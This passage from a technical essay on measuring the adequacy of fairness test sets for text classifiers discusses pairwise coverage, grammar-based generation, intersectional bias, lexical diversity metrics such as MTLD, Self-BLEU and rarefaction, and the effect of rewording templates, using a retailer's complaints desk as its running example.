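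The ten active test cases leave 20 of the 30 combinations and 14 of the 31 pairs unreached. With a threshold of one, their only maximal uncovered patterns are (X, passive, X) and (X, reported speech, X). The tester can see from these two patterns that the set needs passive sentences and reported speech. For the 15 test cases that reach every pair, the maximal uncovered patterns are the 15 missing combinations, because every broader pattern is covered.

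Asudeh and colleagues summarise this in a single number, the maximum covered level. It is the largest number k for which the data cover every pattern that specifies k values or fewer. The level is 0 for the ten active test cases, 1 for the set with one change at a time and 2 for the set with every pair. Unlike a percentage, it limits how broad any gap in the data can be.

The tester can also use the method to choose which test cases to add. One new test case may fill several gaps, so the goal is to find the smallest set that fills them all. Finding that set exactly is hard for large problems, so Asudeh and colleagues use an approximate method that fills as many gaps as possible at each step. For the ten active test cases, the tester can easily work out by hand that ten more are needed, a passive and a reported version for each topic. That makes 20 in total, but 15 would have been enough if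 the tester had planned for pairs from the start.

In the worst case, even the list of maximal uncovered patterns is very long. Asudeh and colleagues construct an example with equal numbers of items and yes-or-no factors. With 20 of each, there are 184,776 such patterns. A tester with a handful of factors is unlikely to have this problem.

Asudeh and colleagues leave two decisions to people. The first is which gaps to ignore because the combination is impossible or extremely unlikely, such as a teenager with a graduate degree. In fairness testing, the tester should ignore only the impossible ones, since a classifier may treat unusual people worst. The second is the threshold, for which they mention a rule of thumb from sampling of about 30 items per pattern. Covering all 30 combinations at the complaints desk would then take 900 test cases. The rule is not specific to fairness tests, but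 a threshold of one is clearly low, since a single sentence about dress in the passive voice may pass or fail because of some other word in it.

Counting items per pattern also reveals imbalances. Zhang and colleagues report that in StereoSet, another stereotype benchmark, some kinds of bias have many more items than others. A model that improves on those kinds can look fairer overall while remaining biased on religion or gender. Reporting the detection rate separately for each topic avoids this problem.

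### Pairwise tests on tabular data

Researchers first used pairwise coverage for fairness testing on tabular data, where each input is a row of values such as a loan applicant's age, job and savings. The program Aequitas tested classifiers for this kind of data by picking rows at random, changing a protected attribute such as sex, and checking whether the decision changed. It then searched for more failures near those it had found.

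Random picking produced different results each time, so every run missed some discrimination. In *Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing*, Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada (2021) therefore replaced the random rows with an evenly spread set based on combinations of values. They tested three models on each of two datasets and found more cases of unfairness than the earlier method had. Their program mixes tests that cover pairs with tests that cover larger combinations and does not exclude impossible rows.

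Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2022), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, used only pairwise combinations and excluded some rows. They trained four types of classifier on each of three datasets: census records for predicting income, German credit records, and COMPAS, which contains criminal records for predicting reoffending. For each row in a pairwise test set, they checked whether changing one or both protected attributes altered the classifier's decision.

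| Dataset | Pairwise tests | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 676 | 58 | 25 | 23 | 11 |
| German credit | 81 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 26 |
| COMPAS | 64 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 4 |

The last four columns, which count the failed tests, show that fairly small test sets found violations in all twelve classifiers. But Patel and colleagues did not compare these sets with random sets of the same size, so the table does not show how much the choice of pairs contributed to the result.

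Their way of excluding rows is also questionable, because rules learned from common cases can remove the rare ones that matter most in a fairness test. An algorithm turns regularities in the training data into rules about which rows are possible. In their invented example about university admissions, the algorithm derives the rule that applicants from California always have a final score of at least 70. No test will then include a Californian with a score of 65, though such a person could easily apply.

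A further difficulty with text is that a sentence contains much more than its topic, form and sentiment. "My coat was mocked by the Sikh assistant" and "My scarf was laughed at by the Sikh girl on the till" count as the same combination, but a classifier may treat them differently. A row in a table, by contrast, consists entirely of its values, so a test set that contains a pair of values has tested that pair in at least one complete input.

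### Covering a grammar

A grammar, in this context, is a set of rules from which a program can build sentences. A small one for the complaints desk might look like this:

```
Complaint → Person Verb Object
Person    → "The" Religion "assistant"
Religion  → "Christian" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "Sikh"
Verb      → "mocked" | "praised"
Object    → "my work" | "my budget" | "my family" | "my coat" | "my prayer"
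```

The program starts from the top rule and picks one alternative at each step. To make a test case, it keeps all the choices except the religion, which it sets to each of the four values in turn. A grammar is more flexible than a list of templates because a new rule can change the structure of many sentences.

*ASTRAEA* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2022) used this method to test 18 language systems. Eleven analysed sentiment, and the others filled in missing words or worked out which person a pronoun refers to. One test case compared "The CEO feels enraged" with "The cleaner feels enraged". Google's sentiment service scored the CEO's sentence at −0.7 and the cleaner's at +0.6, although both are clearly negative. In total, ASTRAEA generated 573,200 test cases, of which 102,536 (about 18%) revealed a fairness violation.

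The first grammar took about 30 to 45 minutes to write, and adapting it to another task took 10 to 15 minutes. The sentences are mostly well formed, averaging 97.4 out of 100 on the grammar checker Grammarly. In a survey of 205 people, a sample of them scored 6.3 out of 10 for making sense, compared with 7.8 for sentences written by people. Neither check shows whether the sentences in a test case differ only in the attribute being tested. One of ASTRAEA's tests for racial bias compares "Tia" with "Mark", which also changes the apparent gender. Another set of tests randomly pairs gendered words, such as "father" and "girlfriend".

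ASTRAEA uses grammar coverage as its adequacy criterion. This makes it a partial exception to the finding of a survey, also led by Soremekun, that nobody had worked on the adequacy of fairness tests. ASTRAEA counts how many of the grammar's words and phrases appear in the tests, which is a form of single-value coverage, and how many pairs of sensitive terms appear. In the sentiment tests, random generation reached 98.7% of the words and phrases but only 16.1% of the pairs (14,366 of 89,089), so reporting the first figure alone would make the test set look much more thorough than it is.

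In the small grammar above, for example, five test cases can use every word if each has a different object and some have "mocked" and others "praised". But they reach only five of the ten verb-object combinations.

After the random phase, ASTRAEA calculates how often each word appears in failing test cases and picks the worst words more often. This directed phase found 54% more violations than the random phase, from 10% fewer test cases. Over all tasks, however, the share of words and phrases covered fell from 98.9% to 89.7%, and the share of pairs from 22.5% to 18.1%. Soremekun and colleagues regard this as a success, since the directed phase aims to find as many violations as possible. But many of the additional violations are probably further examples of problems the random phase had already found, like the ten garments in the first section. It therefore makes sense to cover the grammar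 first and then look more closely at the words that fail.

Even full coverage of a grammar includes only the sentences that the grammar can produce. The small grammar above cannot produce a passive sentence, a question or a customer's own account of their religion. *GenFair* argues that ASTRAEA's grammars poorly reflect how people really write.

### Adding a second attribute

So far the test cases at the complaints desk have compared people by religion only. A classifier might treat Sikh men and Christian women fairly but not Sikh women. Testing for this requires identity terms for both attributes, such as "the Sikh saleswoman", and the numbers grow quickly:

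| Attributes | Versions of each sentence | Sentences in 30 test cases | Comparisons in each test case | Pairs of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4 | 120 | 6 | 71 |
| Religion and gender | 8 | 240 | 28 | 99 |
| Religion, gender and three age groups | 24 | 720 | 276 | 147 |

The last column includes the attributes as factors, so it starts at 71 instead of 31. Its values grow much more slowly than the number of sentences. The number of comparisons grows fastest, and this affects the detection rate because one large gap is enough for a test case to fail. A test case with 276 comparisons is therefore more likely to fail by chance than one with six.

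A tester could save effort by comparing the four religions for men only, and the two genders for Christians only. This would take five versions of each sentence instead of eight, but the tests would leave out Sikh, Muslim and Jewish women.

Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, measured how much such a shortcut misses. Their program replaces words connected with race, gender or body in existing texts, such as film reviews and court cases. It changes one attribute, then the other, then both at once. If the classifier's output changes only when both attributes do, they call the error hidden, because tests of single attributes would not reveal it. They tested 18 models, all now old, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and several versions of BERT. Of the errors that appeared when both attributes changed, 16.62% were hidden. The share was 28.13% for film reviews, the only sentiment task,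 and ranged from 6.64% to 38.46% across types of model.

These figures call for some caution. In one film review, the program changes "people" to "trans women" and "British moviegoers" to "Pakistani moviegoers", and only the version with both changes switches GPT-3.5's label from negative to positive. But the two phrases describe different people, so nobody in the review belongs to both groups. In another review, the program changes "funny and cute" to "funny and manly", which replaces a compliment with a word that may not be one.

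Both examples passed the program's validity check, which compares only the grammar of the original and the changed text. The check still discarded 97.58% of about 132 million changed texts. Souani and colleagues estimate that without it, 90.71% of the errors in 16 of the models would have been false. This estimate counts every error from a discarded text as false, although no person judged them. The discarded texts had an average Grammarly score of 73.4, not much lower than the 79.5 for those that passed. The estimate is therefore probably too high, but the "manly" example shows that some invalid cases still pass the check.

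A hidden error also does not prove that a classifier has a special prejudice against people who belong to both groups. Suppose the retailer's classifier gives a sentence about a Christian man a score of 0.34. It subtracts 0.13 if the person is Sikh and 0.09 if the person is a woman:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Sikh | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Neither change alone exceeds the threshold of 0.2, but together they lower the score by 0.22. The test case fails only when both attributes change, even though the two prejudices are separate and their effects add up. If the Sikh woman's score were 0.02, the gap would be 0.32, and the extra 0.10 would suggest something specific to Sikh women. A tester should therefore record all four scores, not only whether the test case failed.

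Souani and colleagues tested only two attributes at a time. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) combines up to four, including religion, occupation, ethnicity and language. It fills 12 templates to make 4,700 test cases for Llama 3 and GPT-4, and describes this coverage as comprehensive. A claim like this is hard to assess without knowing how many combinations are possible, since four attributes with ten values each would give 10,000 for a single template.

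### Do biases depend on only a few factors?

Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because most faults appear when just one or two factors take particular values. Patel and colleagues assume that, similarly, only a few factors may be needed to cause a particular fairness violation, even though many may influence a classifier's behaviour as a whole.

ASTRAEA's results give this some support. In NeuralCoref, a program that works out what pronouns refer to, 98% of the test cases containing "CEO" failed, whatever the rest of the sentence was. Soremekun and colleagues retrained a sentiment classifier on new sentences containing the words that failed most often. They then tested it on those words in sentences from another dataset, whose structures their grammar does not produce, and found about half as many violations as before retraining. If the failures had depended on complicated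 combinations of words, the improvement would probably not have carried over so well.

Souani and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since about 83% of the errors with two changed attributes were not hidden. (Some of these may be errors where a single-attribute version failed the grammar check, which made the comparison impossible.) But the remaining 17% are too many to ignore, and their experiment cannot show how many more errors would have appeared with three attributes.

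Patel and colleagues' experiment does not settle the matter, because they ran only pairwise tests and could not see what tests of three or more factors would have added. On the census and credit data, no test failed on all four types of classifier, which suggests that failures usually depended on the model as well as on the values in a row.

The answer also depends on how the tester defines failure. Suppose a classifier always scores sentences about Sikhs 0.15 lower than the same sentences about Christians, and labels everything below 0.5 as negative. If the Christian sentence scores 0.58, the Sikh one scores 0.43 and the label changes. If the Christian sentence scores 0.34, both labels are negative. The bias is the same in both cases and depends only on religion, but whether the label changes depends on every word that affects the score. A few factors are therefore more likely to explain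 differences in scores than changes of label, so a tester who can see only labels has more reason to test combinations of three or more factors.

The tester at the complaints desk can check the assumption by running all 30 test cases and looking for what the failures have in common. If all six sentences about dress fail and nothing else does, the topic alone explains the result. If only one of the two passive sentences about dress fails, either the sentiment or a particular word also matters. Writing several more passive sentences about dress, with different words and both sentiments, would help the tester find out which.

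## Measuring variety of vocabulary

"My coat was mocked by the Sikh assistant" and "My scarf was laughed at by the Sikh girl on the till" count as the same combination of topic, form and sentiment, although they share only five words. Vocabulary measures quantify such differences. They measure diversity, but testers sometimes treat them as measures of coverage. Kardkovács and colleagues, for example, write that lexical diversity often serves as the measure of domain coverage.

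### The measures on one test case

Take the sentence "The Christian assistant mocked my coat" with its Jewish, Muslim and Sikh versions. The four sentences have 24 running words (counting every repetition) but only 9 distinct words. Dividing the second number by the first gives the type-token ratio:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{distinct words}}{\text{running words}} = \frac{9}{24} = 0.375$$

This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing common words. MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is an attempt to correct for length. A program reads the text in order and ends a segment once it has at least ten words and a type-token ratio below 0.72. In the example, the first ten words contain seven distinct ones, a ratio of 0.70, so the segment ends there. So does the next, for the same reason. The last four words are all different and add nothing to the number of segments.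 The program then does the same from the end of the text backwards and averages the two results:

$$\text{MTLD} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N}{F_{\text{forward}}} + \frac{N}{F_{\text{backward}}}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{24}{2} + \frac{24}{2}\right) = 12$$

N is the total number of words, including repeats, and F is the number of segments, where an unfinished segment can count as a fraction. A higher score means more varied vocabulary. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, uses MTLD only for conversations with at least 100 words from the patient, because the score is unstable for shorter texts. Test sentences are much shorter, so a tester would have to join them into one long text, and the score would then depend on the order of the sentences.

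Other measures count phrases. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. The four sentences in the example each have five pairs of neighbouring words, which makes 20 pairs. Of these, 11 are different, so distinct-2 is 11/20, or 0.55.

Self-BLEU measures how much each sentence overlaps with the others. It uses BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones. The Sikh sentence shares 5 of its 6 words with the other versions, 3 of its 5 pairs, 2 of its 4 three-word sequences and 1 of its 3 four-word sequences. For sentences of equal length, BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares:

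$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{4} \times \frac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.54$$

Self-BLEU is the average over all sentences, which is also 0.54 here because each version has the same overlaps. Higher values mean less variety.

The compression ratio relies on an ordinary compression program such as gzip, which replaces repeated passages with short references to their earlier occurrence:

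$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size of the original text}}{\text{size of the compressed text}}$$

If gzip compresses 10,000 characters to 2,500, the compression ratio is 4. Repetitive text compresses more, so a higher ratio means less variety. Nair and Wang (2025) use this definition in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, but *SPA* (2026) treats lower values as a sign of repetition, so testers should state the formula along with the result. The order of the sentences also affects this score, because gzip only finds repetition within about 32,000 characters, or about 250 sentences of the length BTC-SAM produces.

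All these measures make the example look repetitive because the versions of a valid test case have to be nearly identical. It is better to calculate the scores on only one version of each test case, such as the Christian one. Otherwise a test set that compares four groups will look more repetitive than one that compares two.

### Which measures agree

With so many measures available, a tester could choose whichever makes the test set look most varied. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, looked for a small set of measures that would make the others unnecessary. They calculated nine scores for news summaries by six language models and for the human-written originals, and checked which scores were correlated.

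The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with almost all the scores based on words and n-grams, so it can stand in for them. It correlated only weakly with Self-BLEU and only moderately with self-repetition, so Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting all three. For each four-word sequence in a text, self-repetition counts the other texts that contain it, then takes the logarithm of the total plus one. In the coat example, each sentence shares "assistant mocked my coat" with three others, so its score is ln 4, or about 1.4.

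The low correlation is weaker support for Self-BLEU than it seems, because a score that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. Self-BLEU was 0.003 or less for seven of the nine kinds of text in each of the two news collections. The two higher values, from the models Mistral and StableBeluga, fell to zero when Shaib and colleagues cut all the texts to equal length. Self-BLEU may be more informative for test sentences, which are more alike than summaries of different news stories, but the experiment does not show this. Self-BLEU is also slow, because it compares every text with every other. Shaib and colleagues estimated that pairwise scores like this would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 texts. A test set with 6,000 cases has only about a seventieth as many pairs, so the calculation is feasible.

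More importantly, Shaib and colleagues conclude that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. Full news articles, averaging 452 words, had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. When the researchers cut the texts to the same length, both ratios were 2.27, so the original difference was not evidence that journalists become more repetitive as they go on.

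Later work supports this. Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, had language models write thousands of video scripts, and used several measures to pick the most diverse of ten scripts. The compression ratio favoured short scripts in 37% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, even though they calculated it on at most 128 words of each script. They propose adding a penalty to the type-token ratio:

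$$\text{PATTR} = \frac{\text{distinct words}}{\text{running words} + |\text{running words} - \text{target length}|}$$

The formula leaves the ordinary ratio unchanged for a script of exactly the target length and lowers it for any other. Length still affects the score, in a way that depends on the target the user chooses. With a target of 400 words, the score had a correlation of 0.91 with length, so it strongly favoured longer scripts. With a target of 275, the correlation was close to zero. Customers' complaints have no target length, so the formula is of little use to the retailer.

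*Diverse, not Short* (2025) takes a simpler approach, ranking each text only against others of the same length. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found that giving a language model a detailed persona added very little variety to the text it wrote, compared with specifying a length cutoff.

More recent work suggests that a few scores may not be enough. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compares a language model's texts before and after nine rounds of training on its own output. In one setting, the number of distinct tokens (words or parts of words) fell by about 43% (0.81 bits), while the model used the common tokens more evenly. Distinct-2, distinct-3 and Self-BLEU changed by less than 0.024, in no consistent direction, so they did not reflect either change. Self-BLEU also depended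 on how the researchers divided the text into pieces.

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) likewise treats the number of distinct words and the evenness of their use as separate dimensions. A test set that mentions "turban" once and "coat" 99 times has the same two garments as a set that mentions each 50 times, but it is a much weaker test of turbans. Entropy combines both dimensions in one number, and Parziale and colleagues use it to decide when to stop generating prompts.

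### BTC-SAM's published figures

Kardkovács and colleagues compare BTC-SAM with three earlier test sets by the number of distinct words per test case. In the table below, the numbers of test cases, sentences and distinct words come from their paper. The number of running words is the number of sentences multiplied by the average sentence length.

| Test set | Test cases | Sentences | Running words | Distinct words | Distinct words per test case | Distinct words per 1,000 running words |
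|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,507 | 3,014 | 44,000 | 2,971 | 1.97 | 67 |
| BTC-SAM (Llama) | 2,808 | 9,133 | 232,000 | 4,220 | 1.50 | 18 |
| BTC-SAM (GPT) | 5,898 | 23,562 | 520,000 | 5,693 | 0.97 | 11 |
| BiasTestGPT | 8,382 | 17,304 | 310,000 | 4,077 | 0.49 | 13 |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 4,320 | 8,640 | 62,000 | 135 | 0.03 | 2 |

The paper gives slightly different ratios of 1.97 for CrowS-Pairs, 0.96 for BTC-SAM with GPT, 0.47 for BiasTestGPT and 0.015 for the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The last figure matches 135 words divided by 8,640 sentences; dividing by the 4,320 test cases would give 0.031. The BiasTestGPT figure matches dividing by half its number of sentences. These slips do not change the ranking, and the Equity Evaluation Corpus has by far the lowest ratio by any calculation.

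A bigger problem with the ratio is that its rankings may reflect little more than the size of the test sets. Leaving aside the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the more test cases a set has, the fewer distinct words it has per test case. Similarly, in the last column, the more running words a set has, the fewer distinct words it has per thousand, and BTC-SAM with GPT falls behind BiasTestGPT.

This is expected because vocabulary grows more slowly than text. Linguists describe the growth with the Herdan-Heaps law, V = K × N^β, where V is the number of distinct words, N is the amount of text, and K and β depend on the text. For English, β is often around 0.5, so four times as much text contains only about twice as many distinct words. The ratio of distinct words to test cases then falls by about half, even if the new sentences are as varied as the old ones.

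The figures for the individual steps of BTC-SAM with GPT show the effect within a single test set:

| Step | Test cases | Distinct words | Distinct words per test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentences | 928 | 2,761 | 2.98 |
| Different wording | 3,575 | 4,951 | 1.38 |
| Different sentence structure | 873 | 3,142 | 3.60 |
| Additional ideas | 522 | 1,950 | 3.74 |
| All steps together | 5,898 | 5,810 | 0.99 |

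The paper gives the total number of distinct words as 5,810 here and 5,693 in its comparison with other test sets. The complete set has a lower ratio than any of its four parts, even though combining the parts cannot remove any words.

The rewording step is meant to widen the vocabulary, but it has the lowest ratio of the four. Its prompt calls for synonyms, antonyms and wording as different as possible from the original. The low ratio may reflect the number of sentences, since this step produced almost four times as many test cases as the first one. If the tester had instead generated 3,575 sentences in the same way as the first 928, they would contain about 5,400 distinct words with β at 0.5, or about 4,700 with β at 0.4. The rewording step produced 4,951, which lies between these estimates, so the published figures do not show whether rewording made the vocabulary richer or poorer than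 more sentences of the original kind would have.

Kardkovács and colleagues also infer that BTC-SAM's sentences have greater lexical diversity because they are longer, averaging 22.08 words with GPT, compared with 14.75 for CrowS-Pairs. But a longer sentence doesn't necessarily contain more relevant vocabulary. "My coat was mocked by the Sikh assistant" has eight words. "My coat, which is the coat that I wore to the shop, was mocked by the Sikh assistant in the shop" has 21, but five of the added words are repetitions, and the other eight include no trait, job or garment that the classifier might link to Sikhs.

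### Comparing sets of equal size

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, because a larger sample nearly always contains more of them. They solve it with rarefaction, which means drawing many random subsets from the larger sample, each the size of the smaller sample, and averaging the number of species they contain.

Suppose one test set has four cases, three about coats and one about a scarf, and another has two, one about a coat and one about a turban. Both sets contain two kinds of garment. Of the six possible pairs of cases from the first set, three include the scarf and so contain two kinds of garment, and the other three contain only coats. The average is 1.5 kinds per pair, compared with 2 for the second set, so the second set is more varied at equal size.

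For single words, a formula gives the average without any drawing:

$$E(V_n) = \sum_{w} \left[1 - \frac{\binom{N - f_w}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\right]$$

N is the number of running words in the full text, n is the size of the subset, and f_w is the number of times the word w occurs in the text. The fraction is the probability that the subset does not contain w, so the sum adds up each word's chance of appearing in the subset. Dividing the sum by n gives a measure that linguists call HD-D, usually with n set to 42.

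Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, tested ten measures on essays by English learners, comparing scores for longer and shorter samples of the same essays. HD-D was the least affected by length. In six of eight analyses, more than 99.9% of the variation in its scores came from differences between essays rather than sample length. The plain type-token ratio did very badly. MTLD did much better, but its ranking of some essays changed with sample length.

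When rarefying a test set, it is usually better to draw whole test cases than single words. *Quantifying biodiversity* (Gotelli and Colwell, 2001), a review of the method for ecologists, explains that species tend to cluster, so drawing individual plants from all over a forest overestimates how many species a small plot would contain. Words also cluster. For example, a sentence with "kippah" is more likely than others to contain "synagogue".

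Gotelli and Colwell also warn against comparing equal numbers of plots when some contain more trees. A young forest can seem richer in species than an old one because its trees are smaller and more of them fit into each plot. Test cases also differ in size. A BTC-SAM case has about 88 running words across its four versions, while a CrowS-Pairs case has about 30 across its two, so a random 1,507 cases from BTC-SAM would contain about three times as much text as CrowS-Pairs. The tester should keep one version of each case, draw whole cases, and plot the number of distinct words against the number of running words.

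Some of the comparisons don't need this. BTC-SAM with Llama has more distinct words than BiasTestGPT, from fewer test cases and fewer running words, so its vocabulary would still be larger if BiasTestGPT were cut to the same size. The same is probably true of BTC-SAM with GPT. With one version per test case, it would have about 130,000 running words, against 150,000 for BiasTestGPT, and before that reduction it has 1,600 more distinct words.

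The comparison with CrowS-Pairs needs rarefaction, because CrowS-Pairs has the fewest test cases and the highest ratio. CrowS-Pairs may well remain ahead after rarefaction, since *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) finds that vocabulary grows much faster with size in human writing than in text from language models. The two test sets also cover different kinds of bias, so comparing only their sentences about religion would be more informative.

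Rarefaction would also show whether BTC-SAM's rewording step widened the vocabulary. The language model wrote up to four new versions of each original sentence, so the tester could pick one of them at random for each original, count the distinct words, and average the counts over many such draws. The step widened the vocabulary if this average is clearly above the figure for the originals at an equal number of running words. Kardkovács and colleagues published their sentences, so anyone can run this test.

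A single subset size may not be enough to compare test sets. Gotelli and Colwell point out that the curves for two collections can cross, and Bestgen found such reversals with HD-D. Small subsets mostly reflect common words, while large ones give more weight to rare words. A test set with a few garments in equal numbers might score higher than one with many rarely mentioned garments at 100 test cases, but lower at 1,000. The tester should report results at several sizes, including the full size of the smallest set.

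### Identity terms, concept terms and filler words

Even a fair comparison of vocabulary counts every word equally, although a word like "turban" adds more to coverage of a bias domain than "the" does. A new identity term tests whether the classifier treats the group differently under another name, and a new concept term tests another possible stereotype, but replacing "award" with "prize" does neither.

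The three test sets from the complaints desk show how much a total can hide:

| Test set | Distinct words | Identity terms | Concept terms | Sentiment words | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten garments | 19 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten refund stories | about 130 | 4 | 1 | about 20 | about 105 |
| One plain sentence per situation | 19 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The refund stories have almost seven times as many distinct words as the other sets but only one concept term, "refund". The other two sets have the same totals, although one covers one topic and the other covers all five.

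Filler words are also likely to make up most of the vocabulary in large generated sets. BTC-SAM with GPT lists 27 identity terms and 341 concept terms, equal to about 6% of its 5,693 distinct words. BiasTestGPT lists 301 identity terms and 287 concept terms, equal to about 14% of its distinct words. These shares are rough because some of the terms are phrases and the generated sentences contain terms that aren't on the lists. For example, when BTC-SAM rewrote sentences for Latino people, it also used "Mexican", "Cuban" and "Salvadoran".

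Rewording a test sentence can accidentally change the words that identify the group or the stereotype. BTC-SAM turned "The Asian engineer won the prestigious award for his groundbreaking research in robotics" into "The Eastern technician secured the esteemed prize for his innovative study in automation". The rewrite adds eight distinct words, so any measure of vocabulary would count it as a success. Six of those words only describe the achievement differently. But "Eastern" is a vaguer identity term than "Asian", although the prompt did not allow the model to change the person's group, and "technician" replaces the job that the stereotype is about.

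Filler words matter somewhat because they can push a score closer to the point where the label changes, and a classifier may react to a group only in certain phrasings. Sentiment words matter more, since a test set with only "mocked" and "praised" reveals little about how a classifier treats milder complaints. A word count can't show whether richer wording finds more bias in practice, so that has to be tested by experiment.

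Removing stop words, the very common words such as "the" and "was", before counting partly helps. *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian bias benchmark, does this for its type-token ratio. But "esteemed" and "colourful" are not stop words, so most of the variety in the refund stories would remain. Counting "mock", "mocks" and "mocked" as one word also helps, especially when comparing English with a language that has more word forms, such as Spanish.

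The tester at the complaints desk already has lists of identity terms and concept terms, and can report how much of each list the test sentences cover instead of a diversity score. The tester has to decide how to count some words, such as "turban", which is an identity term in "the man in the turban" and a concept term in "the assistant mocked my turban". There is no such list for filler words, so a rarefied count is the best available measure of their variety.

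The tester should also count which identity terms occur with which concept terms. Suppose the list has three ways of referring to each religious group (its name, a typical surname and a garment) and 20 concept terms. Twenty test cases per group are enough to use every word on the list, but they include only 20 of the group's 60 pairings, while 60 test cases can include them all. If the filler words are the same, both sets have the same number of distinct words, and the larger set has a lower ratio of distinct words to total words.

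## Measuring variety of sentence structure

"The Sikh assistant mocked my coat" and "My coat was mocked by the Sikh assistant" describe the same event, and a vocabulary measure detects only the added "was" and "by". A classifier may still score the two sentences differently, and the difference may be larger for one religious group than for another.

### Rewording a template without changing its meaning

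The best-known evidence that phrasing affects fairness tests comes from Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They reworded templates from published bias tests by hand, for example by changing the tense, switching between active and passive, or adding a few harmless words. A small group of experts reviewed the new versions and decided by majority vote which to keep. The team then tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with both the original and reworded templates.

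For sentiment analysis, they started from the seven templates with emotion words in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. One pair looks like this:

- Original: "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]."
- Reworded: "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation."

They filled the person slot with male and female terms and tested whether the average scores differed. They then sorted each template into one of three categories: higher scores for men, higher scores for women, or no significant difference. Of the 40 reworded templates, 13 fell into a different category from their original.

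The pair above comes from one of the two stable templates, where all six rewordings favoured men, as the original did. The template "I made [person] feel [emotion]" was less reliable. The original showed no significant difference, but three of its five rewordings did, so a tester who used only the original would have missed the bias.

Still, the problem is probably smaller than 13 out of 40 suggests. Nine of the 13 went from favouring men to no significant difference, and three went the other way. A small change in scores can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Only one rewording reversed the direction of the bias. Some rewordings also changed the vocabulary, so sentence structure cannot explain all the differences.

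A second task, natural language inference, gives cleaner evidence about structure. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The test pairs a sentence about someone such as an accountant with the same sentence about a man or a woman, and the right answer is always "neutral". With active sentences, the model answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues made the sentences passive, it answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for female words.

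The largest change was in a task where the model fills in a missing word. With the template "[Target] is [attribute]", the model linked 21.10% of negative traits more strongly to men than to women. The average for four rewordings was 55.27%, which the paper reports as an increase of 162%. Reporting the change as an increase is a little misleading, because an unbiased model would score 50%, and the new average is closer to that than the original score. The results for individual rewordings are more informative. Changing "is" to "was" gave 70.96%, and changing it to "can be described as" gave 2.74%.

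### Whether newer models are as sensitive

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models with the AUGMENT framework. The framework uses two other language models to rewrite test items in five ways: changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style formal, and using African American English. To test for social bias, they rewrote the short text before each question in BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions with three possible answers.

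The average effects were small. Over all five kinds of rewriting, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.2% of its original value, and no bias score changed by more than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. But these averages combine larger changes in opposite directions. For Gemma 3 12B, the most accurate of the nine models, switching the voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

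These results don't show that newer models are robust. Six of the nine models answered at most 34% of the BBQ questions correctly, which is about chance, and rewording a question makes little difference to a model that is mostly guessing. AUGMENT also kept the original text whenever no rewrite passed its checks, which shrinks the measured effect.

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran bias tests on three language models with 54 versions of the prompt, which combined three openings, three sets of instructions, three closing lines and two orders. The team did not reword the test items, because they considered rewording whole benchmarks by hand infeasible and feared that a language model would add its own biases. The experiment is therefore about instructions, which matter only if the retailer's classifier is a general language model with a prompt. Asking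 the models to reason step by step made their answers more consistent across the 54 versions but also strengthened their preferences when they had to choose between two groups.

The form of the question had a much larger effect. In one benchmark, models decide who should receive something valuable, such as a kidney transplant. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between a man and a woman, its preference for the woman was 0.77, where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing her. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked about the man and the woman separately, the gap was below 0.01. A complaints classifier scores one message at a time, so its test resembles the separate questions.

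The most recent check, from November 2026, is in *Seeing Is Locating*, in which Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) study models that assign probabilities to a given list of labels. They asked two commercial models, Jev-1.14 and GPT-6 Luna, to rate places on topics such as the intelligence of the residents, and compared the ratings with infant mortality, as a proxy for poverty. A model trained to look fair on the published prompt should show the least bias with that exact wording, so they tried four alternatives on 500 places: a reworded introduction, paraphrased topics, a five-point scale and a reversed scale.

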